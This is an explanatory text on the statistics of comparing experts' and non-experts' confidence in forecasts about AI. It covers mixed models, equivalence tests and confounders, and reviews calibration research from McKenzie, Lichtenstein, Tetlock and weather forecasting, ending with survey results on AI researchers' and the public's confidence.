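The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across a set of tests at or below 5%. Suppose a researcher tests for a gap in confidence between experts and non-experts on each of four claims and gets p-values of 0.4%, 1.5%, 3% and 20%. The researcher starts with the smallest and multiplies it by four, the number of tests, which gives 1.6%. Multiplying the next by three gives 4.5%. Both results are below 5%, so both gaps are still significant. Multiplying the third by two gives 6%, so the researcher stops and counts neither of the last two gaps as significant. The plain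 Bonferroni correction would multiply every p-value by four, leaving only the smallest below 5%.

Dreksler and colleagues applied Holm's method to a long list of comparisons, mostly about moral and policy questions, which raised the p-value for the comparison of mean dates from 0.5% to 20%. This correction protects against picking out lucky results, but it also makes real gaps harder to find, especially when researchers ask many other questions.

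To show that the confidence gap between experts and non-experts differs from one claim to another, a researcher has to test the difference between the gaps directly, not test each gap separately. Suppose the gap is 6 points on one claim and 4 on another, each with a standard error of 2.4. Only the 6-point gap is statistically significant, but the gaps differ by just 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 if the errors are independent. These results therefore don't show that expertise matters for one claim and not the other.

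### A model of people and claims together

A mixed model uses every answer while allowing for the fact that answers from the same person, or about the same claim, tend to be alike. For person i and claim j, it can take this form:

confidence_ij = a + b·expert_i + u_i + v_j + w_j·expert_i + e_ij

Here expert_i is 1 if the person is an expert and 0 otherwise. The other terms are:

- a is the average confidence of non-experts across claims.
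- b is the average confidence gap.
- u_i is how much surer or less sure this person is than their group in general.
- v_j is how much surer or less sure non-experts are about this claim than about the average claim.
- w_j is how far the gap on this claim departs from the average gap.
- e_ij is whatever remains, such as a slip of the mouse or a person's special interest in one claim.

Anna's rating of 90 on claim 1 shows how the terms add up. In the invented table, a is 52.5 and b is 12.5. Anna is 10 points above the average expert, non-experts are 12.5 points less sure about claim 1 than about the average claim, and the gap on claim 1 is 27.5 points larger than the average gap. Her rating is therefore exactly 52.5 + 12.5 + 10 − 12.5 + 27.5 = 90. Real answers would leave remainders, and researchers would estimate the terms with software instead of reading them off the table.

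To see why b is the average gap, take a typical person from each group, so that u_i and e_ij are zero. On claim j the expert's confidence is a + b + v_j + w_j, and the non-expert's is a + v_j. The difference is

gap_j = b + w_j

The w_j terms average zero across claims, so b is the average gap in confidence between experts and non-experts. Their standard deviation, τ, measures how much the gap varies from claim to claim. If τ is zero, the gap is the same on every claim. If τ is large compared with b, then b is a poor estimate of the gap on any one claim.

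Suppose b is 3 points, τ is 7 points, and the gaps are normally distributed. Experts are then less confident than non-experts about any claim whose w_j is below −3, which is 3/7 (0.43) of a standard deviation below the mean. This is true of a third of claims. The middle 95% of gaps run from about −11 to +17 points. A large enough study could establish beyond reasonable doubt that experts are more confident on average, but that would not justify assuming they will be more confident about the next claim. If τ were 1.5 points instead, experts would be less confident about only about 2% of claims.

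Reversals may be systematic. If experts are more confident than non-experts about next year's data centers but less confident about 2050, the researcher can add the number of years ahead to the model, along with its product with expert_i. The coefficient on the product shows how the gap changes with each additional year, and τ then measures only the variation that the number of years ahead doesn't explain.

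The meaning of a published coefficient depends on how the groups were coded. Judd and colleagues code the two groups as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so their coefficient b is half the gap between the groups. They also explain which terms a given design can separate. In an ordinary survey, nobody answers both as an expert and as a non-expert, so the data cannot show how much expertise would change a particular person's confidence. Differences between people in the effect of expertise therefore become part of u_i.

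Leaving out the claim terms repeats the original mistake. Judd and colleagues have seen published analyses that treat the items as if each person had a separate set, when everyone responded to the same ones. Such an analysis may look sophisticated because it uses a multilevel model, but it ignores the possibility that different items would have given a different result.

### Why ten claims limit the conclusion

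Researchers accept that the people in a survey are a sample and that other people would have answered somewhat differently. The claims they are asked about are also a sample, and other claims would have drawn somewhat different answers. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticized language researchers for testing people on a particular list of words and drawing conclusions about language in general, without accounting for the choice of words in their statistics. Wolsiefer explains that an analysis that ignores variation between items supports conclusions about new participants only if they see exactly the same items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny had earlier offered mixed models as a general solution in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

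If a ministry only wants to know whether experts are surer than the public about three particular forecasts, the researcher can report the three gaps in confidence without treating the forecasts as a sample. *Statistical inferences* calls this narrow inference, as opposed to broad inference about cases that nobody observed. The conclusion "Experts are more confident about AI" is broad because it extends beyond the three forecasts.

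For a survey in which everyone answers all J claims, the squared standard error of b is

τ²/J + (σ_u² + σ_e²/J) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ_u and σ_e are the standard deviations of u_i and e_ij, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of experts and non-experts. More people shrink only the second part. The first part, τ²/J, depends on the claims alone. With τ = 7, σ_u = 15 and σ_e = 20, the standard errors are:

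| Experts | Non-experts | Claims | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 400 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.2 |

Quadrupling the number of claims reduces the standard error slightly more than multiplying the number of people by a hundred. With ten claims, the standard error cannot fall below 7/√10, or 2.2 points, however many people take the survey, so an average gap of 3 points would not be significant. The study would need at least 22 claims for a 3-point gap to be twice the standard error.

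*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* makes the same point about power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. As the number of participants grows, power usually levels off at a maximum that is below 100% and may be low. This maximum depends on the size of the effect, the number of items and how much the items vary. Judd and colleagues plot power against the number of participants, up to 4,096, for sets of 8 and 32 items in a design where each item belongs to only one of the two conditions.

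Ten claims are also too few to estimate τ well, or how often the gap reverses. Even if the researcher knew each of the ten gaps exactly and their standard deviation was 7, the true τ could plausibly be from about 5 to 13. With an average gap of 3 points, the gap would reverse on between 27% and 41% of claims, before allowing for error in the average.

Researchers can avoid tiring people with a long survey by giving each participant only some of the questions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote 71 short descriptions of what AI might do and gave each participant a random 15. About 25 of the 119 academic AI experts and about 230 of the 1,100 members of the German public rated each description.

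Participants rated how likely each development was within ten years. These ratings do not measure confidence, but they show how an average can mislead. Experts gave higher ratings overall, but the public gave higher ratings to some statements, including "AI will destroy humanity". The main test compared people's average ratings, treating the 1,219 people as the sample. It supports a conclusion about these 71 developments but does not show whether another list would give the same result.

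A mixed model can't correct for a biased choice of claims. Survey organizers tend to choose claims that are in the news or that policymakers care about, and experts may be unusually sure or unsure about those. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers who repeat a study draw new items as well as new people, and often more of them. For AI forecasts, that would mean asking about different claims, preferably chosen by someone outside the original team.

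### Uncertainty and disagreement in a group forecast

A group's combined forecast mixes its members' uncertainty with their disagreement, and the law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Imagine picking a person i at random from the group and then drawing an outcome Y from that person's forecast. The law is

V[Y] = E[V(Y|i)] + V(E[Y|i])

where E means the average and V the variance. The first term is the average of the members' own variances, which measures within-forecaster uncertainty. The second is the variance of their central forecasts, which measures between-forecaster disagreement.

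The proof takes a few lines. Let m_i and s_i² be the mean and variance of person i's forecast. The variance of anything is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For one person, the average of Y² is therefore s_i² + m_i². For the whole group, it is E[s_i²] + E[m_i²]. Subtracting the square of the group's average gives

V[Y] = E[s_i²] + E[m_i²] − (E[m_i])²

and the last two terms are the variance of the m_i.

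Suppose Anna and Carla forecast the percentage of hospitals that will use robot nurses in 2040. Anna's mean is 20% and Carla's is 40%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their average variance is 25. Their means are each 10 points from the group mean of 30%, so the variance between them is 100. The pooled variance is the sum of these, 125, which gives a pooled standard deviation of 11.2 points, more than twice that of either forecast.

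Two non-experts, Ben and Ella, both have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Because they agree, their pooled standard deviation is also 8. By that measure the non-experts are the more confident group, even though each expert is more confident than either non-expert. A researcher measuring confidence should compare the individual standard deviations, 5 for the experts and 8 for the non-experts, and report disagreement separately.

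Comparing the groups by the share of the variance that comes from uncertainty is also a mistake. That share is 20% for the two experts and 100% for the two non-experts. If Anna and Carla moved their means further apart, the experts' share would fall even though neither had become more certain. For the same reason, the roughly even split that Murphy and colleagues found among experts doesn't show whether experts are more or less confident than other people.

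The average variance can misrepresent a typical group member because a few people with very wide ranges can dominate it. If one person's standard deviation is 2 points and another's is 10, the average variance is 52, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.2 rather than 6. The median interval width is a better guide to the typical person.

### Showing that two groups are equally confident

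A p-value above 5% is not evidence that experts and non-experts are equally confident, because small studies often fail to detect large gaps. If the estimated gap is 1 point with a standard error of 6, the data are compatible with no gap, but also with experts being 10 points more confident.

An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the confidence of experts and non-experts differs by at least a set margin. The researcher chooses this margin, the smallest gap that would matter, before looking at the data. It might be 5 points, because many people round their answers to the nearest 10. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, the first for whether the gap is above −5 and the second for whether it is below +5. If both are significant, the researcher concludes that the groups are equivalent within the margin. A quicker way to get the same result is to check whether the 90%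 confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5.

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −8.9 to 10.9 | Can't tell |
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Different from zero, but equivalent within 5 points |

The last row means that the gap is real but small, which is not a contradiction. Whether the groups count as equivalent depends largely on the margin. Someone who thinks a 2-point gap matters would not call these groups equivalent, so it helps if researchers choose the margin before they see the results and justify their choice.

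When a study covers many claims, experts and non-experts can be equally confident on average but differ widely on individual claims. If the average gap b were zero and τ were 10, the groups would differ by more than 5 points on about six claims in ten. To say that experts and non-experts are equally confident about AI in general, a researcher has to show both that b is close to zero and that τ is small.

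### Answers on scales with ends and steps

Answer scales have a minimum and a maximum, but the tests and models above treat confidence as a number that can rise or fall without limit. If non-experts average 95 out of 100 on an easy claim, experts can average at most 5 points higher, however much they know.

The gap in confidence between experts and non-experts can vary across claims on one scale and stay nearly constant on another. Suppose 50% of non-experts and 62% of experts say they are sure about a hard claim, and 95% and 97% say so about an easy one. The gap is 12 percentage points on the hard claim and 2 on the easy one. But the odds of being sure are higher for experts by a similar factor in both cases, about 1.6 and 1.7. In a logistic model, which uses the logarithm of the odds, the gap would therefore be nearly the same for both claims. Neither scale is wrong, so a researcher who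 reports that the gap shrinks on easy claims should check whether the finding holds on both scales.

Verbal scales pose another problem. Coding "not sure", "fairly sure", "very sure" and "certain" as 1 to 4 assumes that the steps between them are equal, which they may not be. An ordinal model instead assumes that people have an underlying degree of sureness and choose a phrase according to which cutoffs it passes. Suppose non-experts' sureness follows a bell curve, and 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of them choose the four phrases. If experts are half a standard deviation surer on average and use the same cutoffs, the shares will be about 7%, 24%, 38% and 31%. The model can then describe the difference between the groups with one number, the half standard deviation. That number is misleading if experts must be surer than non-experts before they say "very sure", because higher cutoffs have the same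 effect on the answers as lower confidence.

Models of probabilities and extremity also need to account for answers that cluster at certain values. Beta regression suits percentages between 0 and 100 but can't handle answers of exactly 0 or 100, so researchers model those separately. Extremity, the distance of an answer from 50%, has a cluster at zero because some people answer exactly 50%. A two-part model estimates how many people in each group give an answer other than 50%, and how far from 50% those answers are. Experts might choose an answer other than 50% more often than non-experts but stay closer to 50% when they do, which a single average would hide.

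### Differences between the groups besides expertise

Even a precisely estimated gap in confidence between experts and non-experts may be largely due to confounders, which are differences between the groups, other than knowledge of AI, that also affect confidence. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the experts had a median age of 36.5 and 78% were men, while the public had a median age of 51 and 48% were men. The experts also answered in English and the public in German. If younger people, men or people answering in a foreign language use rating scales differently, part of any gap will come from these differences in scale use.

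Brauner and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for the unequal sizes of the two groups and repeated key analyses with random subsets of the public about as large as the expert group. These are useful checks on precision, but they don't correct for the age difference between the groups, because random subsets of the older public sample are still older than the experts.

Reweighting can adjust for differences between experts and the public, such as age, that are related to confidence. Suppose people under 40 have an average confidence of 60 and older people 50, whether or not they are experts. If 80% of experts but only 40% of the public are under 40, the averages are 58 and 54, and experts seem 4 points more confident. The researcher can count each younger member of the public twice and each older one a third of a time, so that the public has the experts' age mix. The public's average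 becomes 58 and the gap disappears. Weighting reduces precision, so 600 members of the public weighted in this way give an average about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would.

Similarly, matching pairs each expert with a non-expert of the same age, sex, education and country, and discards people without a match. The researcher can instead add these characteristics to the mixed model. All three methods need some overlap between the groups. Nobody in Brauner and colleagues' public sample answered in English, so no weighting of their data can separate language from expertise. Education is nearly as hard to separate, because many AI researchers have doctorates and few members of the public do. Researchers in other fields might be a better comparison group.

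Analysts can also adjust for too much. In Dreksler and colleagues' study, AI researchers used generative AI considerably more often than the public did. Adjusting for that difference would mean comparing the researchers with the public's heaviest users, and would remove some of the experience that makes someone an expert.

Low response rates are harder to deal with, because survey researchers know little about the people who didn't reply. Of the 9,407 AI researchers who received Dreksler and colleagues' invitation, 6.2% took part. Suppose half of all researchers would rate their confidence at 60 and half at 40, and that 8% of the more confident half reply but only 4% of the others. The average among those who reply will be about 53 instead of 50, however many invitations go out. Weighting by age or country won't fix this unless those traits predict confidence. Dreksler and colleagues reduced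 one source of bias by saying in the invitation only that the survey was related to AI, so people could not decide whether to reply based on how sure they felt about machine consciousness.

The researchers and the public may also have differed in effort. The researchers received $50 each and took a median of 30 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for the public. However, time spent is a weak measure of care, because the researchers had an extra section to complete and the recorded times included any breaks taken with the survey open. Attention checks measure care more directly, and 12 of the 838 members of the public were excluded for failing one.

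A stronger remedy is to have the same people answer as experts on some claims and as non-experts on others. McKenzie and colleagues used such a crossed design outside AI. Suppose AI researchers and climate scientists both forecast AI and the climate, and rate their confidence as follows:

| | AI claims | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 60 | 50 |
| Climate scientists | 55 | 65 |

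In this example, AI researchers are 5 points more confident than climate scientists about AI claims, and climate scientists are 15 points more confident than AI researchers about climate claims. If expertise adds the same amount of confidence in both fields, the average of the two gaps, 10 points, is a better estimate of that amount than either gap alone. Apart from any effect of expertise, the climate scientists are 5 points more confident than the AI researchers, perhaps because they are older. This lowers the gap on AI claims and raises the gap on climate claims by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average.

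Judd and colleagues call this arrangement counterbalanced. General differences between people, the u_i in the mixed model, no longer add to the standard error, so researchers can also detect smaller gaps with the same number of people. But they still can't assign expertise at random. People who feel confident in their thinking about AI may be more likely to build a career in it, and the same may be true of climate scientists and their field. In a crossed design, this self-selection would look like an effect of expertise.

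## Controlled experiments on expertise and confidence in other fields

Psychologists have compared experts with non-experts in fields where the right answers are already known or become known within days, which is rarely true of forecasts about AI. The results conflict, partly because the studies measured confidence differently and partly because the experts' actual advantage in knowledge varied.

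### An experiment in which both groups were experts

McKenzie and colleagues ran their crossed experiment in the fall of 2002. They put the same 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry, such as what percentage of Americans went online every day, and half were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego. For each question, participants gave a low and a high value that they were 90% sure the answer fell between. McKenzie and colleagues told them to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but participants missed about 24 on average.

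Half the questions on each subject asked for a percentage and half for a quantity, such as IBM's revenue. The two types gave different results:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Hit rate, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| Interval width, percentage questions | Narrower | Wider |
| Interval width, quantity questions | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
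| Distance from midpoint to truth, both types | Smaller | Larger |

On the percentage questions, experts centered their intervals closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but also made them narrower, which lowers it. These effects nearly canceled out, leaving the experts' hit rate 3 points higher. The p-value for this gap was 9%, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 6.5 points. Experts may have been slightly better calibrated, but both groups fell more than 45 points short of the 90% target.

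The professionals were 17 years older than the students on average, and 65% of them were men, compared with 24% of the students. On percentage questions, they also had higher hit rates on both subjects, even though they knew less about the university. The crossed design let McKenzie and colleagues cancel out fixed differences like these by looking at the interaction, which is how much the difference between the groups changed from one subject to the other. The students gave narrower intervals than the professionals about the university and wider ones about IT. Neither fixed differences between the groups nor a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions can produce this reversal. The remaining alternative explanation is something else that changes with the subject as knowledge does, such as a wish to seem well informed about one's own industry.

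The students gave narrower intervals than the professionals on both sets of quantity questions, so expertise had no visible effect on width there. On the IT questions, the students combined narrow intervals with large errors, which lowered their hit rate. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers caused this. The true values averaged more than 27 billion for IT and about 12,000 for the university. A student who has no idea whether US businesses spent $10 billion or $500 billion on software would need an interval that looks absurdly wide.

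They think this result is the exception and that experts and non-experts will usually have similar hit rates. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for so general a claim. The statistical tests treated the participants, but not the questions, as a sample, and there were only ten questions of each type on each subject. The participants also knew about a subject but had no practice making estimates about it. A student, for example, knows the campus but doesn't forecast enrollment professionally. Many AI researchers are in a similar position when they give dates in surveys.

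### What people expect of experts

In a second experiment, 136 other students from the same university read the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They expected the experts' 90% intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time, far above the actual 44%. For non-experts, they expected 48%, close to the actual 41%. The students expected nearly as much of their fellow students on questions about the university as they did of the experts, so awe of professionals doesn't explain the mistake. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower intervals with midpoints closer to the truth.

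McKenzie and colleagues point to a difference in feedback. People can see immediately how wide an interval is, but they may not find out for years whether it contains the truth, and they need to check many intervals to judge someone's calibration. They therefore have many chances to learn that experts give narrow ranges, but few to learn how often those ranges miss.

### Why better estimates may not raise the hit rate

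Yaniv and Foster had already proposed that people give intervals that are too narrow because they want them to be informative as well as accurate, and these aims conflict. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Yaniv and Foster studied only non-experts and found that people whose midpoints were closer to the truth also gave narrower intervals, so the hit rate stayed roughly constant.

An interval contains the truth when the error, measured from the midpoint, is no more than half the width. The hit rate therefore depends only on the size of the errors relative to the widths. Halving both leaves it unchanged. A simple formula in the spirit of Yaniv and Foster's account shows why someone might keep the two in proportion. Suppose people choose the width g that minimizes

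e/g + a ln(g)

where e is the average error they expect to make and a is how much they care about being informative. The first term penalizes errors that are large for the width, and the second penalizes vagueness. The slope of this expression is −e/g² + a/g, which is zero when

g = e/a

The best width is then proportional to the expected error. With a = 0.75, an expert whose estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average gives intervals about 13 points wide, and a non-expert who is off by 20 points gives intervals about 27 points wide. If their errors follow bell curves, both have a hit rate of about 40%. To reach 90%, the expert's intervals would need to be about 41 points wide and the non-expert's about 82.

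In this model, both people know exactly how large their errors tend to be. Their hit rates are low because they give the range they think is most useful instead of the 90% range the researcher asked for. Real people may well misjudge their errors too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. But if the model is even partly right, experts can have good reason to give narrower intervals than non-experts and still be just as overprecise.

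### Currency forecasters, finance students and auditors

Professional currency forecasters did not show this pattern. *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy* (Önkal, Yates and colleagues, 2003) compared 40 professionals with 57 sophisticated amateurs at predicting exchange rates one day and one week ahead. The professionals were usually more accurate, but the groups overlapped considerably. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the hit rates for 90% intervals were between 40% and 56%, and the groups did not differ in hit rate or interval width. Perhaps both groups based their widths on the same recent exchange-rate movements, which any amateur can look up. If the professionals' better predictions did not raise their hit rate at the same width, their advantage can't have been very large.

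Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) found that graduate students of finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when they forecast changes in stock prices. However, McKenzie and colleagues point out that the two groups made very similar predictions, and that the students divided their probability among six fixed ranges, such as a rise of between 5% and 10%, instead of giving intervals. This matters because the format of a question affects overconfidence.

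The graduate students were also only what the researchers called semi-experts, and people with a little knowledge may be more overconfident than those with none or a lot. *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (Lackner et al., 2024) found that overconfidence about science peaked at intermediate levels of knowledge. It measured overconfidence as the tendency to give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", so the result isn't directly comparable with a stock forecast. But if the peak is real, a study that compares only two groups could find that the more knowledgeable group is either more or less confident, depending on how much each group knows.

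Two further studies tested experts without a comparison group of non-experts. Russo and Schoemaker (1992) asked professionals in advertising, oil and money management about their own industries, and their 90% and 95% intervals typically contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. Tomassini and colleagues (1982) got much better results from auditors who estimated account balances. The auditors' 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers had trained the auditors in detail on probability and let them revise their answers, so the good results may come from the training rather than from expertise in auditing.

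### Knowing more and knowing how much one knows

Experts might know more answers than non-experts, and they might also have a better sense of which answers they know. Psychologists call the second ability metaknowledge. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a series of experiments designed to separate the two, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in full in 1977. In most of the experiments, people chose between two answers and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right.

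People with no relevant knowledge were right about as often when they felt sure as when they were guessing. One group got 53% right when judging whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, and another got 47% right when predicting whether stocks would rise or fall over the next three weeks. A group that first studied ten handwriting samples labeled as European or American got 71% right on ten new samples. They were also much better calibrated than a group that had studied unlabeled samples and got 51% right. The researchers supplied the knowledge themselves, so self-selection can't explain the difference.

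Across 16 such tests, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while the average stated probability ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence rose with knowledge, but less than half as fast, so people were overconfident when they knew little and underconfident when they knew a lot. This complicates comparisons between experts and non-experts. Experts get more answers right on any given set of questions, and that alone can make them look better calibrated, or even underconfident.

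To remove this advantage, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students happened to get 76% right on both. They were no better calibrated on psychology, which suggests that expertise does not bring a special sense of the limits of one's knowledge. However, students in their first years of graduate training have only modest expertise, and the result might not hold for professors.

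An older experiment by Oskamp (1962), which Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe, did include people with long experience. Oskamp asked 28 undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones to judge from 200 personality-test profiles whether each hospital patient had a psychiatric or a purely medical condition. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 70% right and an average confidence of 78%. On the easiest profiles, all three groups were underconfident. Oskamp then taught half of the undergraduates four simple rules and told them how they were doing. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, as high as that of the best experts, while their confidence stayed at 78%, so they became less overconfident.

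### Confidence in right and wrong answers

In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, measuring their confidence in right and wrong answers separately. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But they were also at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, notes in its summary that getting more answers right could explain the experts' lower overconfidence.

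An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. Anna, the robotics engineer, and Ben, who knows little about robots, answer the same 100 questions about them.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 55% |
| Average confidence when right | 85% | 75% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Average confidence overall | 84% | 73% |
| Overconfidence | 4 points | 18 points |

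Anna is more confident than Ben in every row that measures confidence, but much less overconfident. Her confidence drops by only 5 points when she is wrong, the same as Ben's. Someone who asks her a single question therefore learns very little about whether she is right from how sure she sounds, and she is more confident when she is wrong than Ben is when he is right. Han and Dunning used several measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On one of them, resolution, experts scored about as low as non-experts.

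These findings make it hard to say whether experts are better at judging how confident to be. Their stated confidence was closer to their accuracy when averaged over many questions, but on the questions they got wrong, it was no help and possibly a hindrance. This matters for AI because experts may be no more accurate than anyone else when forecasting distant dates, in which case they would differ only in being more confident.

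### Real expertise and feeling like an expert

Some people claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. To measure it, researchers mix invented terms with real ones and ask people how familiar they are with each. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, people who rated their financial knowledge highly claimed to know more nonexistent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. The research comprised five studies with 570 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. The society suggests that a person who feels knowledgeable about biology may find an invented word like "meta-toxin" familiar because it sounds like biology.

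Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, later separated real from self-perceived expertise. They found that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to overclaim, while people who thought they knew more were more likely to. Real expertise protected most among people who also considered themselves experts. The evidence includes a meta-analysis of 17 of the team's own studies. The effect isn't large, and OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the paper, calls it "a modest protection".

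Spotting an invented term is easier than forecasting, since an expert can know nearly all the real terms in a field but nobody knows what AI will do in 2040. The result still supports the worry about surveys that let people declare themselves AI experts. These self-declared experts will include people who know a lot and people who only feel that they do, and Atir and colleagues' findings suggest that the two groups will err in different directions.

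### Journal editors and junior researchers

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) measured self-rated confidence in a task much closer to forecasting, because participants could not simply know the answers. The study had 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals, and 174 junior researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, read short descriptions of research ideas from published papers. The descriptions left out the methods, results, journal and author. Participants placed each idea in one of four quality tiers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A placement counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the paper.

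| | Editors | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (chance is 25%) | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Average confidence | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| Average confidence when correct | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when incorrect | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The two groups were almost equally confident, and in both of them confidence barely correlated with correctness. The correlation is statistically significant among junior researchers and not among editors, but the juniors gave 2,530 ratings and the editors only 384. The tests also treated ratings from the same person as independent, which overstates the evidence. Familiarity with the topic did not predict correctness among the editors either.

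The juniors had expertise too, so the study compares more expertise with less and can't show how confident an outsider would be. A journal's tier is also a rough measure of an idea's quality, and some ratings counted as "incorrect" may have been good judgments. But Gong and colleagues show that seniority may add little to confidence when the task is hard for everyone. Editors get some feedback, since they see which papers their journals accept, but they never learn how good the rejected ideas would have been.

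### How weather forecasters became well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to expert overconfidence. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, an astronomer for the government of Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 forecasts for which he had recorded how certain he was. Of those he considered almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he considered doubtful. Of the many later studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, the most impressive is of the US Weather Bureau. From April 1967 to March 1968, its forecasters' probabilities of rain differed from the actual frequency by an average of 3 percentage points for the period just ahead and 5 points for a later period.

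Knowledge of the weather can't be the only reason later forecasters did better. In a 1951 study, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were mostly too high. They may have been hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet. The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought the later forecasters did better because they had years of practice with probabilities and were making their ordinary forecasts at work rather than answering questions in an experiment.

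A laboratory study supports the idea that feedback matters. Adams and Adams (1958) asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how sure they were. After each of five sessions, 14 of them saw how their confidence compared with their results. By the fifth day, the average gap between the two had shrunk by 48%. It grew by 36% in a control group of six people who did not see this comparison. The groups were tiny, but the people who received feedback improved within a week, presumably without learning much new about the task.

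The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts' forecasts for 20 years and found them only slightly more accurate than chance, according to Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*. Better-known experts did worse than obscure ones. Mars argues that late feedback keeps experts from correcting their confidence, and that social recognition keeps it high even when they go beyond what they know. The paper is a theory with no new data. Political experts do get slower feedback than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. An expert who predicts the fall of a government may wait years for the outcome, and can often say afterward that it nearly happened.

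But some political forecasts are well calibrated. In 1975 Fischhoff and Beyth reported on 150 Israeli university students who had given probabilities for 15 possible results of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. The students were not experts on foreign affairs and had no practice with probabilities, but their estimates came very close to the actual frequencies. Lichtenstein and colleagues had no explanation. With only 15 events, luck could account for much of the result.

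### Which of these conditions AI forecasting shares

Forecasters get quick feedback on only some claims about AI. They can learn within a year how well the best model did on a benchmark or how much companies invested in data centers. Someone who forecasts that artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2050 gets no such feedback, and may retire before the forecast can be checked.

Even 100 questions may be too few to reveal that someone is poorly calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a person who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. In their simulations, a 100-question test could make this person look perfectly calibrated up to half the time. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day makes 100 within four months, but an AI researcher who answers an occasional survey may never make that many. AI forecasts also tend to be wrong together, because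 one surprisingly strong model can make predictions about programming, mathematics and jobs wrong at once. A forecaster may therefore learn less from 100 AI forecasts than from 100 forecasts of rain.

Weather patterns change little from year to year, so a forecaster who has learned which conditions bring rain about 30% of the time can keep using that knowledge. Some parts of AI are similarly stable, such as the regular trends in computing. But benchmarks become less useful as models approach the top score, and researchers replace them with harder ones that nobody has a record of forecasting. An event that has never happened has no past frequency to learn. If AI is like the other fields, experts are most likely to be well calibrated about recurring, short-term quantities, and there is little reason to expect good calibration about the distant dates that attract the most attention.

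Practice on other subjects might make up for some of this. Adams and Adams (1961) gave eight people four days of feedback on tasks such as estimating the share of blue dots in a pattern and lifting weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated about pairs of words than eight people who had done the same tasks without feedback. Superforecasters have had much more practice, but on questions that resolved within months.

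## Surveys that ask people how sure they are of their AI forecasts

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience will exist, and then how sure they were of their estimates. The US adults came from Prolific, an online platform where people take surveys for pay, in proportions that matched the population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

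Respondents rated their overall confidence in their estimates on a slider from 0% to 100%. The slider had seven labels, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", with "somewhat confident" near the middle.

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 520 | 769 |
| Mean confidence | 52.2 | 52.9 |
| Median confidence | 51 | 52 |
| Standard deviation | 27.0 | 28.2 |
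| Middle half of answers | 30 to 74 | 30 to 76 |

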